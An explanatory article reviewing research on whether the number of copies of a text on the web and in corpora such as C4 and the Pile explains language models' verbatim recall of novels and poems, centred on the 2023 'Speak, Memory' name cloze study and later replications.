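# Do duplicate counts explain verbatim recall in large language models? Search hits from the web, C4 and the Pile

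## What is verbatim recall, and why might copies explain it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reproduce some published texts word for word but not others. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's model GPT-4 on passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with a character's name masked out, and the model supplied the right name 98% of the time. It averaged 2.6% on novels nominated for the Pulitzer Prize and 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

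Repetition may explain a gap that large. *Alice* is out of copyright and many websites reproduce it in full or quote it, so a collection of web text probably contains its sentences many times. A prize-nominated novel from the 1970s may appear once, in fragments, or not at all. Researchers test this explanation by counting how often short passages from each text appear in search engine results or large text collections, then checking whether the texts with the most matches are the ones a model recalls best.

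### How training favours an exact string

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an introductory example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

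Training sets those probabilities. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with "Mary had a little lamb". Given "Mary", the model outputs its probabilities for the next word. The training program compares them with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make "had" somewhat more probable after "Mary". It then does the same with "Mary had", and so on through the whole collection of text, or corpus.

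The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the loss, which expresses how improbable the model finds a text, averaged per token. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it).

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one given 0.99 adds 0.01. A lower loss therefore means that the model gave the text's tokens higher probabilities.

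A single training update changes a model's probabilities very little. Most sentences occur once in a corpus, so their effects accumulate only through what they share with other sentences, such as grammar, stock phrases and common facts. A sentence repeated word for word a thousand times pushes the same predictions in the same direction each time. Almost every document that contains "Mary had a little" continues with "lamb", so a model lowers its loss by putting nearly all the probability on that word.

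To recite a passage, a model must give a very high probability to each correct token. The probability of generating an exact string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that gives the right token 0.9 at every step will produce a given 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it succeeds 60% of the time. Ordinary fluent text has much lower per-token probabilities, so Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe a memorised text as one where the distribution is so sharply peaked that a single continuation dominates. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's downloadable model, the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and had it choose the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). It continued with the text of the first Harry Potter book, and the top token had a very high probability every time.

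Repetition also has to counteract forgetting, because training on other text changes the same parameters and can undo the effect of a passage. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for this in Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They split the change in a passage's loss at each training step they studied into the part caused by the passage itself and the part caused by all other data. For passages that occurred more than five times in the training data and that the finished model could recite, the other data pushed the loss up from early in training until the end, and each new occurrence of the passage brought it back down. The effect sizes are rough because the samples were small (32 passages of each kind) and the team simulated the training steps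 instead of replaying the originals. But the result gives a concrete reason why a passage often can't be recovered from a model after one exposure but can be after hundreds.

### Recall and memorisation

A model recalls a text verbatim when it produces the text, or a missing piece of it, exactly as written without being given those words. The last condition rules out copying from the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told a chat model to repeat passages they gave it, and it repeated passages from its training data at the same rate as passages it had not been trained on.

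Memorisation is the storing of particular training text in a model. Researchers can't locate a text such as *Alice* in the parameters, so they infer memorisation from recall or from an unusually low loss. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) found no universally accepted definition in their survey of the field, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*. Many experiments use a version of the definition that Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. Under this definition, a string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token opening p followed directly by s, and the model, given p, produces s under greedy decoding. Their example is the training text "My phone number is 555-6789", where the number is extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of the first four words. An extraction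 test gives the model the openings of many training passages and checks whether it continues each one word for word, commonly for 50 tokens.

Recall is an imperfect test of memorisation. A model may have memorised a text and still not produce it under any prompt a tester tries. It may also complete a text it was not trained on, because the ending was easy to guess. Cooper and colleagues measured the second problem on Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training corpus is public. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it completed passages from outside its training data correctly about 24% as often as passages from inside it. So roughly a quarter of the apparent recall at that length was predictable prose. Cooper and colleagues count *Speak, Memory* among the studies that overstate extraction because their targets are too short or their prompts give the target away. A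 single name is a short target, but guessing alone is unlikely to reach 98%.

### What counts as a copy

The unit of counting is usually the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "Mary had a little lamb its fleece was white as" is a 10-gram, and the run that starts one word later and ends in "snow" is another. A full-length novel contains tens of thousands of 10-grams, nearly all of which appear only in that novel and in texts that quote it, so searching for one as an exact string is an easy way to look for copies of the book.

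A duplicate is a second occurrence of the same string. A near-duplicate differs slightly from the original, so an exact search misses it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of near-duplicates from real corpora. One is a sentence of news commentary that appears with and without one comma. Another is a pair of airline advertisements that differ only in the place names, the starting month and the number of flights a week. The paper also reports an exact duplicate, a 61-word sentence about wedding decoration that occurs 61,036 times in one widely used corpus, even though the corpus's makers had already tried to remove repeated text. Developers remove repeated text before training, a step called deduplication. Lee and colleagues used one method to delete repeated strings of 50 tokens or more and another to delete nearly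 identical pages.

Deduplication can leave only a few copies of a text in a model's training data even when the text is widespread on the web, so a string's copy count can differ greatly from its hit count. The copy count is the number of times the exact string occurs in a model's known training corpus. The hit count is the number of results that a search engine or corpus index reports for the string, whether or not the model trained on the indexed text.

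### C4, the Pile and the web index

Google researchers introduced C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) to train their model T5. They built it from the pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected in April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reported that the cleaned English version has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, and they built a searchable index of it. The cleaning removed every line that does not end in a terminal punctuation mark, which must remove many lines from a poem. It also discarded any page containing any word from a list of obscenities, so one word could exclude a whole novel posted as a single page.

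The Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) is a broader mixture than C4, with 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, computer code, Wikipedia and a filtered portion of Common Crawl. It is a more natural place than C4 to look for novels because it also includes about 101 GiB of books in Books3, which came from a private file-sharing site, and 11 GiB of pre-1919 titles from Project Gutenberg, the free library of public-domain works. Some sources are repeated within a single pass over the Pile. On average, one pass covers the web pages once, Books3 one and a half times, the Gutenberg books two and a half times and Wikipedia three times. A plain count of matches therefore misses a difference in exposure, since ten copies of a sentence in the web pages amount to ten exposures per pass and ten copies in the Gutenberg books amount to twenty-five.

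Unlike a fixed training dataset, a web search index keeps changing. Google describes its own as covering hundreds of billions of pages, with an entry for every word on each page. Crawling software revisits the web continually, so the index reflects the web at the time of the search, which may be years after a model's developers collected their data. Google also tells website owners that it does not index every page it processes, and that it groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent each group. This makes it hard for researchers to use the index to count copies of a text.

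What a match in one of these collections shows about training depends on the model. T5 was trained on C4, and GPT-Neo, an open family of models that Carlini and colleagues tested, was trained on the Pile, so an exact search of the matching corpus gives a copy count. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 trained on. Chang and colleagues think the data probably included pages scraped from the web, which makes C4, the Pile and the search engines reasonable stand-ins, but every number they return for GPT-4 is a hit count. *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes a financial model trained on both C4 and the Pile, notes that C4 overlaps with the Pile's web portion because both draw on Common Crawl. Finding a pattern in both corpora is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in two independent sources.

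### Three claims about copies

"Models memorise what they see often" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

The weakest claim is that copies and recall are associated, meaning that models better recall texts with more copies. Supporting it requires a copy count and a recall score for each of many texts, and a correlation between the two. Anyone with access to a model and a search engine can attempt this, even when the training data are secret. *Speak, Memory* reports such an association for GPT-4 but warns against reading more into it. The paper suggests that popularity may be a confounder, a third factor that influences both quantities and so makes them move together. *Moby-Dick* has many copies on the web because many people read it, and for the same reason it appears often in libraries, study guides and academic journals.

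The causal claim is that extra copies produce the recall. For *Alice*, this means GPT-4 would have supplied fewer names if OpenAI had deleted most of the book's copies from the training data and changed nothing else. Only OpenAI could run that experiment, but researchers can do the equivalent with open models by training twice on corpora that differ in how often certain passages occur. Lee and colleagues did something close to this when they trained models on deduplicated text. The passages were just as famous as before, but these models emitted memorised text about a tenth as often as models trained on the original data.

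The strongest claim is that copy number is sufficient, meaning that it accounts for most of the difference in recall between texts. Showing that copies have a causal effect does not establish this, because other factors could matter more. Testing the claim requires true copy counts and a comparison of texts with about the same number of copies. If recall still varies widely among those texts, other factors are affecting it. There is already some evidence of this. Eichin and colleagues found enough passages to fill one group with those that Pythia recited after five or fewer occurrences, and another with those it could not recite after more than five. The second group is weaker evidence, since "more than five" covers both six copies and six thousand. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, adds that partly overlapping passages can also contribute to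 memorisation, and a count of exact copies leaves those out.

Whether copy number is enough to explain recall also depends on which texts are compared. For the same model, copy number may seem to explain nearly all the variation in recall across texts with anywhere from one to a hundred thousand copies, but almost none of it across fifty novels with two or three hundred copies each.

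## What did the 2023 study of novels and search hits find?

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compared GPT-4's recall of 571 works of fiction with the number of search results for strings from each book. They did this because scholars who study literature by computer were starting to ask ChatGPT and GPT-4 about novels, and a model may do better on a novel it has memorised. Because the training data was secret, the team had to infer from the models' answers which books the models had memorised. The results are now a historical record, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both models.

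### The books and the name cloze

The books date from 1749 to 2020. Ninety-one are classics published before 1923, whose texts come from Project Gutenberg. The newer books are 90 novels nominated for the Pulitzer Prize, 95 bestsellers, 101 novels by Black authors, 95 English-language works from outside the United States and Britain, and 99 works of genre fiction. The team bought printed copies of the newer books, scanned them and converted the scans to text.

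In a name cloze test, a model reads a passage with one name masked and must supply it. The team ran BookNLP, a program that finds characters' names in fiction, over every book. They kept passages of 40 to 60 tokens that consisted of complete sentences and contained one person's name and no other names of any kind. Then they drew 100 passages at random from each book, leaving out any book that had fewer. A book's score is the share of its 100 names that the model gets right.

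One passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, describes a man and his family carrying seed-yams, hoes and machetes to their farm after heavy rain and starting to plant. GPT-4 correctly identified the man as Okonkwo.

The prompt began by telling the model that it had seen the passage in its training data. It then asked for a one-word proper name and required a guess even if the model was uncertain. Two solved examples showed the format, and one used the line "Stay gold, Ponyboy, stay gold" from *The Outsiders*. Running all 57,100 passages through both models cost about $400.

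Chance alone would produce very few correct answers. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would be right 0.6% of the time. In a human test on 100 random passages, the score was 0%. This doesn't rule out a low success rate, since a person who could guess 3% of the names would still score zero on 100 passages about one time in twenty.

The low score without memorisation depends on the strict choice of passages. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the test on scientific preprints that dropped the rule of one name per passage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 46% right on text labelled as part of its training data and 36% on text labelled as outside it, so most of its success there needed no memorisation of the particular passage. Fiction seems to be much harder to guess. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025)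 used a looser name cloze on 20 well-known English books, and OpenAI's later model GPT-4o got 38.6% right. On books from 2024, which the models had probably not trained on, accuracy was close to zero.

### Which books GPT-4 could fill in

After *Alice*, GPT-4's best scores were 76% on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 74% on *The Scarlet Letter*, 72% on *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and 70% on *Emma*. Most of the top twenty are out of copyright, but GPT-4 scored nearly as well on several newer books, including *1984* (57%), *The Fellowship of the Ring* (51%) and *The Hunger Games* (48%).

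Scores then fall steeply. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* got 9% and Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man* 7%. *Bridget Jones's Diary* also got 7% and ranked fiftieth among the books published after 1928, so about 400 of those books scored 7% or less. *Remember to Forget* (Zhang, Seminck and Amsili, 2024) averages the published scores over all the books, giving 6.81% for GPT-4 and 2.51% for ChatGPT.

| Group of books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
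|---|---|---|
| Classics before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Global English-language fiction | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Collections of Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The models scored far higher on science fiction and fantasy than on any other kind of modern fiction, and ChatGPT even did better on it than on the classics. Twelve of GPT-4's twenty best in-copyright books belong to this group. But a few titles strongly affect the average, because the 99 genre novels are spread over five genres, with only about twenty in each. *Harry Potter* alone contributes nearly 4 of the average's 23.5 percentage points, which is more than the average for bestsellers.

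The lowest scores are above the "Mary" baseline. The 1.7% score for the 101 novels by Black authors means about 170 correct names out of 10,100. Always answering "Mary" would give about 60 if it were right as often for these novels as it is overall. For a single book, though, a score of 2% is only two correct names, and another 100 passages could easily give none or four.

The team also tested BERT, an older Google model that fills in masked words, by giving it the passages without the instructions. It scored close to zero on almost every book but got 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. BERT was trained partly on BookCorpus, which its makers described as a collection of free books by unpublished authors. Chang and colleagues found *Fifty Shades* in a public copy of BookCorpus. E. L. James had put the book on a fan fiction site around 2009, before a publisher took it on. The copy also contained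 Diana Gabaldon's *Outlander*, on which BERT had scored 7%, and Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol*, on which it had scored 5%.

This is the only case in the study where the researchers could check a suspicious score against a known training source, and the source contained the book. BERT had trained on the text of *The Lost Symbol* and still supplied only one name in twenty, so a low score is poor evidence that a book was absent from the training data.

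### Recalling the passage or recognising the book

A model can also get a name right without having memorised the passage, if it recognises the book and names a likely character. Yams and machetes strongly suggest *Things Fall Apart* to anyone who knows the novel, and its main character is Okonkwo. Zhang and colleagues, who reused the English passages, found many such hints. Some Harry Potter passages contain "Muggles" or "Quidditch", which are not names of people or places but occur in few other books. BookNLP also missed some real names, including "Hogwarts" and "Voldemort", which stayed in the text. In other passages, the groundskeeper Hagrid's way of speaking identifies the book.

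Recognising the book can raise a model's score considerably on this test. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the main character is the right answer 29.48% of the time, so a model that recognised every book and always named its main character would score more than four times GPT-4's average. The share must be higher for a book with one dominant character. Srivastava and colleagues criticised the 2023 passages for containing too many common character names such as Alice, which makes high accuracy easier. GPT-4's 98% on *Alice* therefore does not mean it had memorised 98 passages word for word.

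ChatGPT's answers for *The Silmarillion* look like this kind of guessing. The right answer was "Melkor" in eight passages, but ChatGPT never gave it. It answered "Aragorn", a hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, four times, although that was never correct for these passages.

Chang and colleagues also found that the books the models knew best influenced their wrong answers about other books. They collected equal numbers of names typical of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of books, ranked by GPT-4's scores, then looked for those names in the wrong answers for the remaining books. Both models gave names from the high-scoring books far more often. The log ratio was 1.37 for GPT-4 and 1.34 for ChatGPT, or nearly four to one if the logarithms are natural.

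The test can also miss memorisation. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2025) gave it to Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta. The model scored zero on *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, compared with 42% for GPT-4 earlier. They doubted that the zero was a fair measure and designed a different test for the small model.

The recall scores in the 2023 study measure a mixture of verbatim recall and general familiarity with a book. Both could plausibly increase with the number of copies in the training data, but only verbatim recall requires the exact words.

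### How the team counted hits

To see whether the web could explain the differences in recall, the team randomly chose ten of each book's 100 test passages and took one 10-gram from each. They did not try to pick well-known lines. One string from the first Harry Potter book was "I got a few extra books for background reading, and".

They then searched for each exact string in Google, Bing, C4 and the Pile. They queried the two search engines through their programming interfaces and the two corpora through searchable indexes from AI2, a research institute in Seattle. Ten strings from each of 571 books made 5,710 strings and almost 23,000 searches. For each source, they averaged a book's ten result counts to get its hit count. This average can hide large differences between strings. If nine strings returned nothing and a much-quoted tenth returned 400 results, the book's hit count would be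 40.

The paper gives the Google averages for six books, which can be set beside GPT-4's scores.

| Book | Average Google results | GPT-4 name cloze |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 3,074 | 76% |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 2,590 | 98% |
| *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* | 1,100 | 61% |
| *Anne of Green Gables* | 279 | 54% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 92 | 48% |
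| *A Game of Thrones* | 41 | 27% |

Spearman's ρ compares the order of the books in the two columns and ignores how far apart the values are. Here the orders differ only in that *Harry Potter* and *Alice* swap places, which gives a ρ of 0.94. Six examples chosen by the authors can't represent the whole set, but the authors ran the same calculation on all the books.

### The correlations

Chang and colleagues calculated ρ separately for books from before and after 1928, roughly the boundary between public-domain and copyrighted books in the United States at the time.

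| Published | Google | Bing | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1928 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| After 1928 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

All eight correlations are positive and statistically significant (p < 0.001), meaning that chance would very rarely produce values this large if hits and recall were unrelated. Among the older books, GPT-4 was usually better at supplying names from books with more hits. This tendency is much weaker among the newer books. The Pile has the highest correlation for the older books and the lowest for the newer ones.

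The authors partly attribute the weaker result for newer books to there being fewer copies of them on the web. The recall scores probably contribute too, because hundreds of newer novels scored so close to zero that their order depends largely on which passages the team happened to sample.

The table covers only GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues used the same hit counts to calculate correlations for all the books, without the split at 1928. GPT-4's correlations were 0.54 with Google, 0.55 with Bing, 0.54 with C4 and 0.46 with the Pile. ChatGPT's were lower, from 0.36 to 0.44, and BERT's were all within 0.02 of zero. If passages from widely copied books were easier to guess, BERT's correct answers might also have correlated with the hit counts. But BERT got so few right that its results are only weak evidence against that explanation.

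### Where the copyrighted sentences were

Chang and colleagues searched for random strings from copyrighted novels and listed the ten websites that most often supplied matches. The Internet Archive's site, archive.org, came first with 337 hits, followed by academia.edu, where academics share papers, with 257, and Goodreads, a book review site, with 234. Next were three study sites, Course Hero (197), Quizlet (181) and LitCharts (148). The last four were FlipHTML5 (124), Genius (118), Amazon (109) and Issuu (98).

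Some of these sites offer whole books to download, while others mostly hold excerpts. Goodreads has pages of quotations collected by users, people quote from books in Amazon reviews, and LitCharts publishes chapter-by-chapter summaries with quotations. The review and study sites supply 869 of the 1,803 hits on the list, nearly half. Since the team chose the strings at random, this suggests that the many short excerpts on the open web together contain much more of a popular novel than its famous lines.

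A model could therefore train on many sentences from a novel even if its developers never included the book itself. The site list doesn't show how often this happens, because people also upload long documents to sites such as Course Hero, and a hit doesn't show how much of the book surrounds the matching string. Zhang and colleagues found some support for the idea when they followed four novels through the training of OLMo 7B, which has a public training corpus and many saved intermediate versions. The model could already supply a missing name from *The Silmarillion*, a copyrighted book, early in training, and its accuracy then changed only gradually. Accuracy on *Pride and Prejudice* rose sharply near the end, around when the researchers think the model trained on the full texts of public-domain books. They suggest that quotations from *The Silmarillion* were scattered through the rest of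 the corpus. OLMo 7B got less than 0.3% of the names right overall, so this evidence rests on a handful of answers.

A study with a much larger sample supports the same conclusion. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) gave the name cloze test to later models on 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, the collection of pirated books in the Pile. They estimated that inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy, and much more for less popular books than for popular ones. They attribute the difference to substitutes, because a model can learn a good deal about a popular book from other pages, so having the full text adds less.

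Some kinds of books are also quoted more than others. Chang and colleagues point out that a novel taught on many school and university courses attracts flashcards and study guides, each with its own excerpts. By choosing what students read, teachers indirectly influence which novels are common on the web, and probably in training data.

### What the authors concluded

Chang and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised a wide range of books, many of them in copyright, with a heavy bias towards public-domain classics, science fiction and fantasy. They found the same pattern on the web and recommended hit counts as "a rough diagnostic" of whether a model has memorised a book. They also found that GPT-4 dated passages more accurately when they came from books it recalled well, so they warned against judging a model's general ability from its performance on *Alice* or *Harry Potter*.

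The abstract describes memorisation as "tied to the frequency" of a book's passages on the web, which is a fair description of the correlations. The introduction makes a stronger claim, that the result confirms earlier findings that "duplication encourages memorization". The correlations alone can't establish that duplication causes memorisation. That claim depends on the earlier work, in which Carlini and colleagues could count copies in a known training corpus.

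The authors did not claim to have shown that any particular book was in OpenAI's training data, a question they called "not answerable" from outside the company. They described the name cloze as one of several ways to measure memorisation, and left the full extent of memorisation in these models to later work. They treated the hit counts as a measure of a book's popularity on the web, and did not try to separate the effect of copies from that of popularity. To address the uncertainty, they preferred that researchers use models with public training data, where anyone can check whether a book is included.

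## Does the pattern hold for other models and other tests of recall?

The association between search hits and recall appears in other models that recall a fair number of names, but it is weak or absent in models that recall almost none. It also appears with other tests of recall, including one that doesn't require the exact words of a book.

### The same passages with open models

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues repeated the name cloze experiment with models that anyone can download. They used the same 57,100 English passages and almost the same prompt, then compared each model's scores with the hit counts that Chang and colleagues had published. They tested Mixtral 8x7B, two versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, OLMo 7B and two sizes of Pythia ("7B" means seven billion parameters). The table gives Spearman's ρ for all 571 books, without the split at 1928.

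| Model | Google | Bing | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.461 |
| ChatGPT | 0.410 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.359 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.305 | 0.313 | 0.306 | 0.233 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.235 | 0.276 | 0.265 | 0.209 |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct | 0.244 | 0.245 | 0.263 | 0.182 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.084 | 0.105 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.107 | 0.086 | 0.120 | 0.098 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.014 | -0.013 | 0.027 | 0.072 |
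| Pythia 7B | -0.027 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

The correlations are weaker for models with lower scores. GPT-4 averaged 6.81% and ChatGPT 2.51%. The three Mistral AI models averaged just under 1%, and the other open models averaged between 0.01% and 0.27%.

A model that gets nearly everything wrong can't show a strong correlation, because almost all the books tie at zero. An average accuracy of 0.01% means about six right answers in the whole experiment, so at least 565 of the 571 books score zero. Even if those six answers came from the six books with the most hits, ρ would be only about 0.18. The few right answers may also be lucky guesses. Always answering "Mary" would score 0.6%, more than OLMo, Llama 2 or Pythia scored. With 571 books, chance alone often produces a ρ anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.08, so Pythia's values are indistinguishable from zero, and those of OLMo and Llama 2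 are barely above that range.

Pythia's result is the most surprising. Its developers trained it on the Pile, so the number of matches there is close to a true copy count and should predict Pythia's recall better than web search hits predict GPT-4's. Yet ρ was 0.072 for the larger model and 0.019 for the smaller. These correlations are little evidence about whether copies matter, because Pythia's scores barely vary. Eichin and colleagues found passages with many copies that Pythia could recite, so the model stores some text that name cloze doesn't detect.

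Zhang and colleagues tested whether misunderstanding the task could explain the open models' results. They trained Mistral 7B further on solved examples from public-domain books, and its average rose only from 0.83% to 0.89%, so they ruled out that explanation. They did not run the same check on Pythia.

Model size is a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models did no better within the Pythia and Mistral families, but those scores were too low to show much. On the 20 well-known books that Srivastava and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B supplied 8.5% of the names and Llama 3.1 405B supplied 33.1%.

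Other findings from 2023 held up better than the correlations. *Alice* was the best-recalled book for almost every model, and Mistral 7B scored 3.5% on science fiction and fantasy, about four times its overall average. Zhang and colleagues also built a French test from 575 books. Models again did better on public-domain works, but recall was so low that the team didn't calculate correlations with search hits.

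### Four novels during OLMo's training

Zhang and colleagues chose four novels based on their copyright status and number of hits. They followed these novels through OLMo 7B's training by testing fourteen saved versions of the model, taken at regular intervals.

| | Few hits | Many hits |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain | *The Mysteries of Udolpho* | *Pride and Prejudice* |
| In copyright | *The Chosen* | *The Silmarillion* |

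*Udolpho* followed the same pattern as *Pride and Prejudice*, rising sharply between steps 450,000 and 557,000, near the end of training. *The Chosen* changed gradually, like *The Silmarillion*, but with smaller swings.

If hit counts alone determined recall, the curve for *Udolpho* should have looked like the one for *The Chosen*. Its late rise fits the team's suggestion that OLMo was trained on the full texts of old books late in training. If so, a low hit count would understate how much of *Udolpho* the model was trained on. But this explanation depends on the order of the training data. Literature is listed last in the description of OLMo's corpus, but the researchers couldn't find a record of which part the model had reached at each step. The curves are also coarse, since one more correct name raises a novel's score by a percentage point.

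### What a correct name shows

A model can answer a name cloze question correctly by recognising the book as well as by remembering the passage, because the vocabulary can reveal which book it is and the main character is often the right answer. Later experiments by Srivastava and colleagues show how well a model can do through recognition.

In the first test, models had to name the title and author of a passage. GPT-4o was right for 92.3% of the English passages, although it could supply only 38.6% of the missing character names. Across all the models, average accuracy in naming the title and author was 63.8% when the character's name was visible and 33.6% when it was masked, as it is in name cloze.

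The team then shuffled the words of each passage, keeping the vocabulary but not the exact string. Name cloze accuracy on English text fell by 11.7 percentage points but remained well above zero. If retrieving the name required the original word order, accuracy should have fallen much further.

Translation gives the clearest evidence. Srivastava and colleagues checked that the books had no published translations in six languages, including Yoruba and Sesotho, then machine-translated the passages into those languages. No model could have memorised these new sentences, but GPT-4o still supplied 6.3% of the names, compared with an average of 1.5% across the models on English passages from books published in 2024. GPT-4o must have connected the translated scenes with what it had learned about the books from other languages.

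Name cloze is still useful despite these results. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag calls it "sharp" for detecting whether a model learned from a particular source. He objects to treating it as a measure of a model's general ability, as he thinks Jia and Nagaraj did. But a model can learn from a source without storing its sentences.

Changes in the test also make scores hard to compare. Jia and Nagaraj reported averages of 11% for GPT-4o, 14% for Claude 3 Haiku and 16% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well above GPT-4's 6.81% in 2023. Their version also masked places and organisations, and 71% of the books whose genre they knew were nonfiction. A model with broad knowledge can often infer a missing city in a history book, so the higher averages don't show that newer models memorised more.

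### Continuing the passage

Because of these weaknesses, Zhang and colleagues tried a test that depends more on exact wording. They put the missing name back into each passage, showed ChatGPT the first ten tokens and asked it to continue. The score is the share of the next ten tokens that match the book. With 100 passages per book, each novel is scored on 1,000 tokens instead of 100 names, so the test can distinguish between books that all score near zero on name cloze.

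For the four novels from the OLMo experiment, continuation scores had a correlation of 0.77 with name cloze scores. Four books are too few to establish that the two tests agree, because four unrelated pairs of scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, almost a quarter of the time. The exception, *The Silmarillion*, is more informative. It scored lower on continuation than its name cloze result would suggest, as expected if some of ChatGPT's correct names were guesses based on recognising Tolkien's world.

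A continuation test needs a baseline because common words sometimes match by chance. A young novelist gave the team an unpublished draft in Chinese, which they translated into English with DeepL. ChatGPT scored 0.005 on 100 excerpts, or about five matching tokens in a thousand. The lowest score among the four published novels was 0.038. The gap suggests that ChatGPT had learned something even from that book, although machine-translated prose may be harder to continue than a novel written in English. The researchers said the check needs repeating with a native speaker's manuscript. Ten tokens is also short enough for some matches to be predictable prose, as Cooper and colleagues found with OLMo 2.

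The number of copies that seems necessary also depends on how strict the test is. *Hubble* (2025), which describes a set of models built for research on memorisation, compares several measures on the same passages. For an 8B model and passages from Wikipedia, memorisation was detectable from loss at four duplicates, but from exact continuation only at sixteen. A ranking based on exact continuation would therefore treat many texts with one copy and four copies as equally unknown, even though the model had learned more of the texts with four.

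### Llama 3 and sixteen novels

Michel and colleagues reused the 2023 hit counts to study whether Llama-3 8B could work out who is speaking in a novel or had memorised the book. The model averaged only 4% on name cloze over 28 novels, scoring zero on 13 of them, so the researchers devised a second test, Corrupted-Speaker-Guessing.

The test replaces a speaker's name throughout a passage with a false one. In a scene from *Persuasion*, for example, Captain Wentworth becomes "Captain Stone". The model receives the altered passage with the book's title and author, and has to name the speaker of a certain line. A model that follows the passage answers "Captain Stone", while one that answers "Captain Wentworth", a name no longer in the passage, has drawn on its memory of the novel. The memorisation score is the share of answers that give the speaker's real name.

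The two tests rank some books very differently. *Alice* had the highest name cloze score, 47%, but scored only 12% on the new test. *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and *The Age of Innocence* both scored zero on name cloze. On the new test, *Dorian Gray* scored 22% and *The Age of Innocence* scored 27%, the highest of any book on that test. A novel published after Llama 3's training data ended scored zero on both tests.

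Sixteen of the novels were also in the 2023 study, so the team could calculate ρ between their scores and the published hit counts.

| Test | Google | Bing | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name cloze | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Corrupted-Speaker-Guessing | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

All eight values are positive, and most are similar to GPT-4's. But estimates from only sixteen books are very rough. The true value for C4, estimated at 0.75, could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the differences between the four sources could easily be due to chance. Michel and colleagues call every value except 0.30 significant. But with sixteen books, ρ must reach about 0.5 to pass the usual two-sided test at 5%, and both values of 0.42 are below that.

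In Corrupted-Speaker-Guessing (second row), the model is given the title and must identify who says a line. It can succeed using information about the plot and characters, even if it can't recite a sentence. Scores on this test still tend to rise with the number of exact matches, so a positive ρ doesn't show that the copies produced verbatim recall in particular.

### Poems recited by chatbots

A poem is short enough for a model to recite in full, which avoids the problem of guessed names. In *The Chatbot and the Canon*, D'Souza and Mimno (2023) asked four models for 240 poems by 60 poets who had published in the United States. They counted a poem as memorised if the number of single-character changes needed to correct the output was at most 30% of the poem's length. This threshold allows for differences in edition and punctuation, but it also accepts some recitations with wrong words.

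| Prompt | ChatGPT | PaLM (Google) | Pythia 12B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and poet | 71 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| First line and poet | 72 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First line only | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

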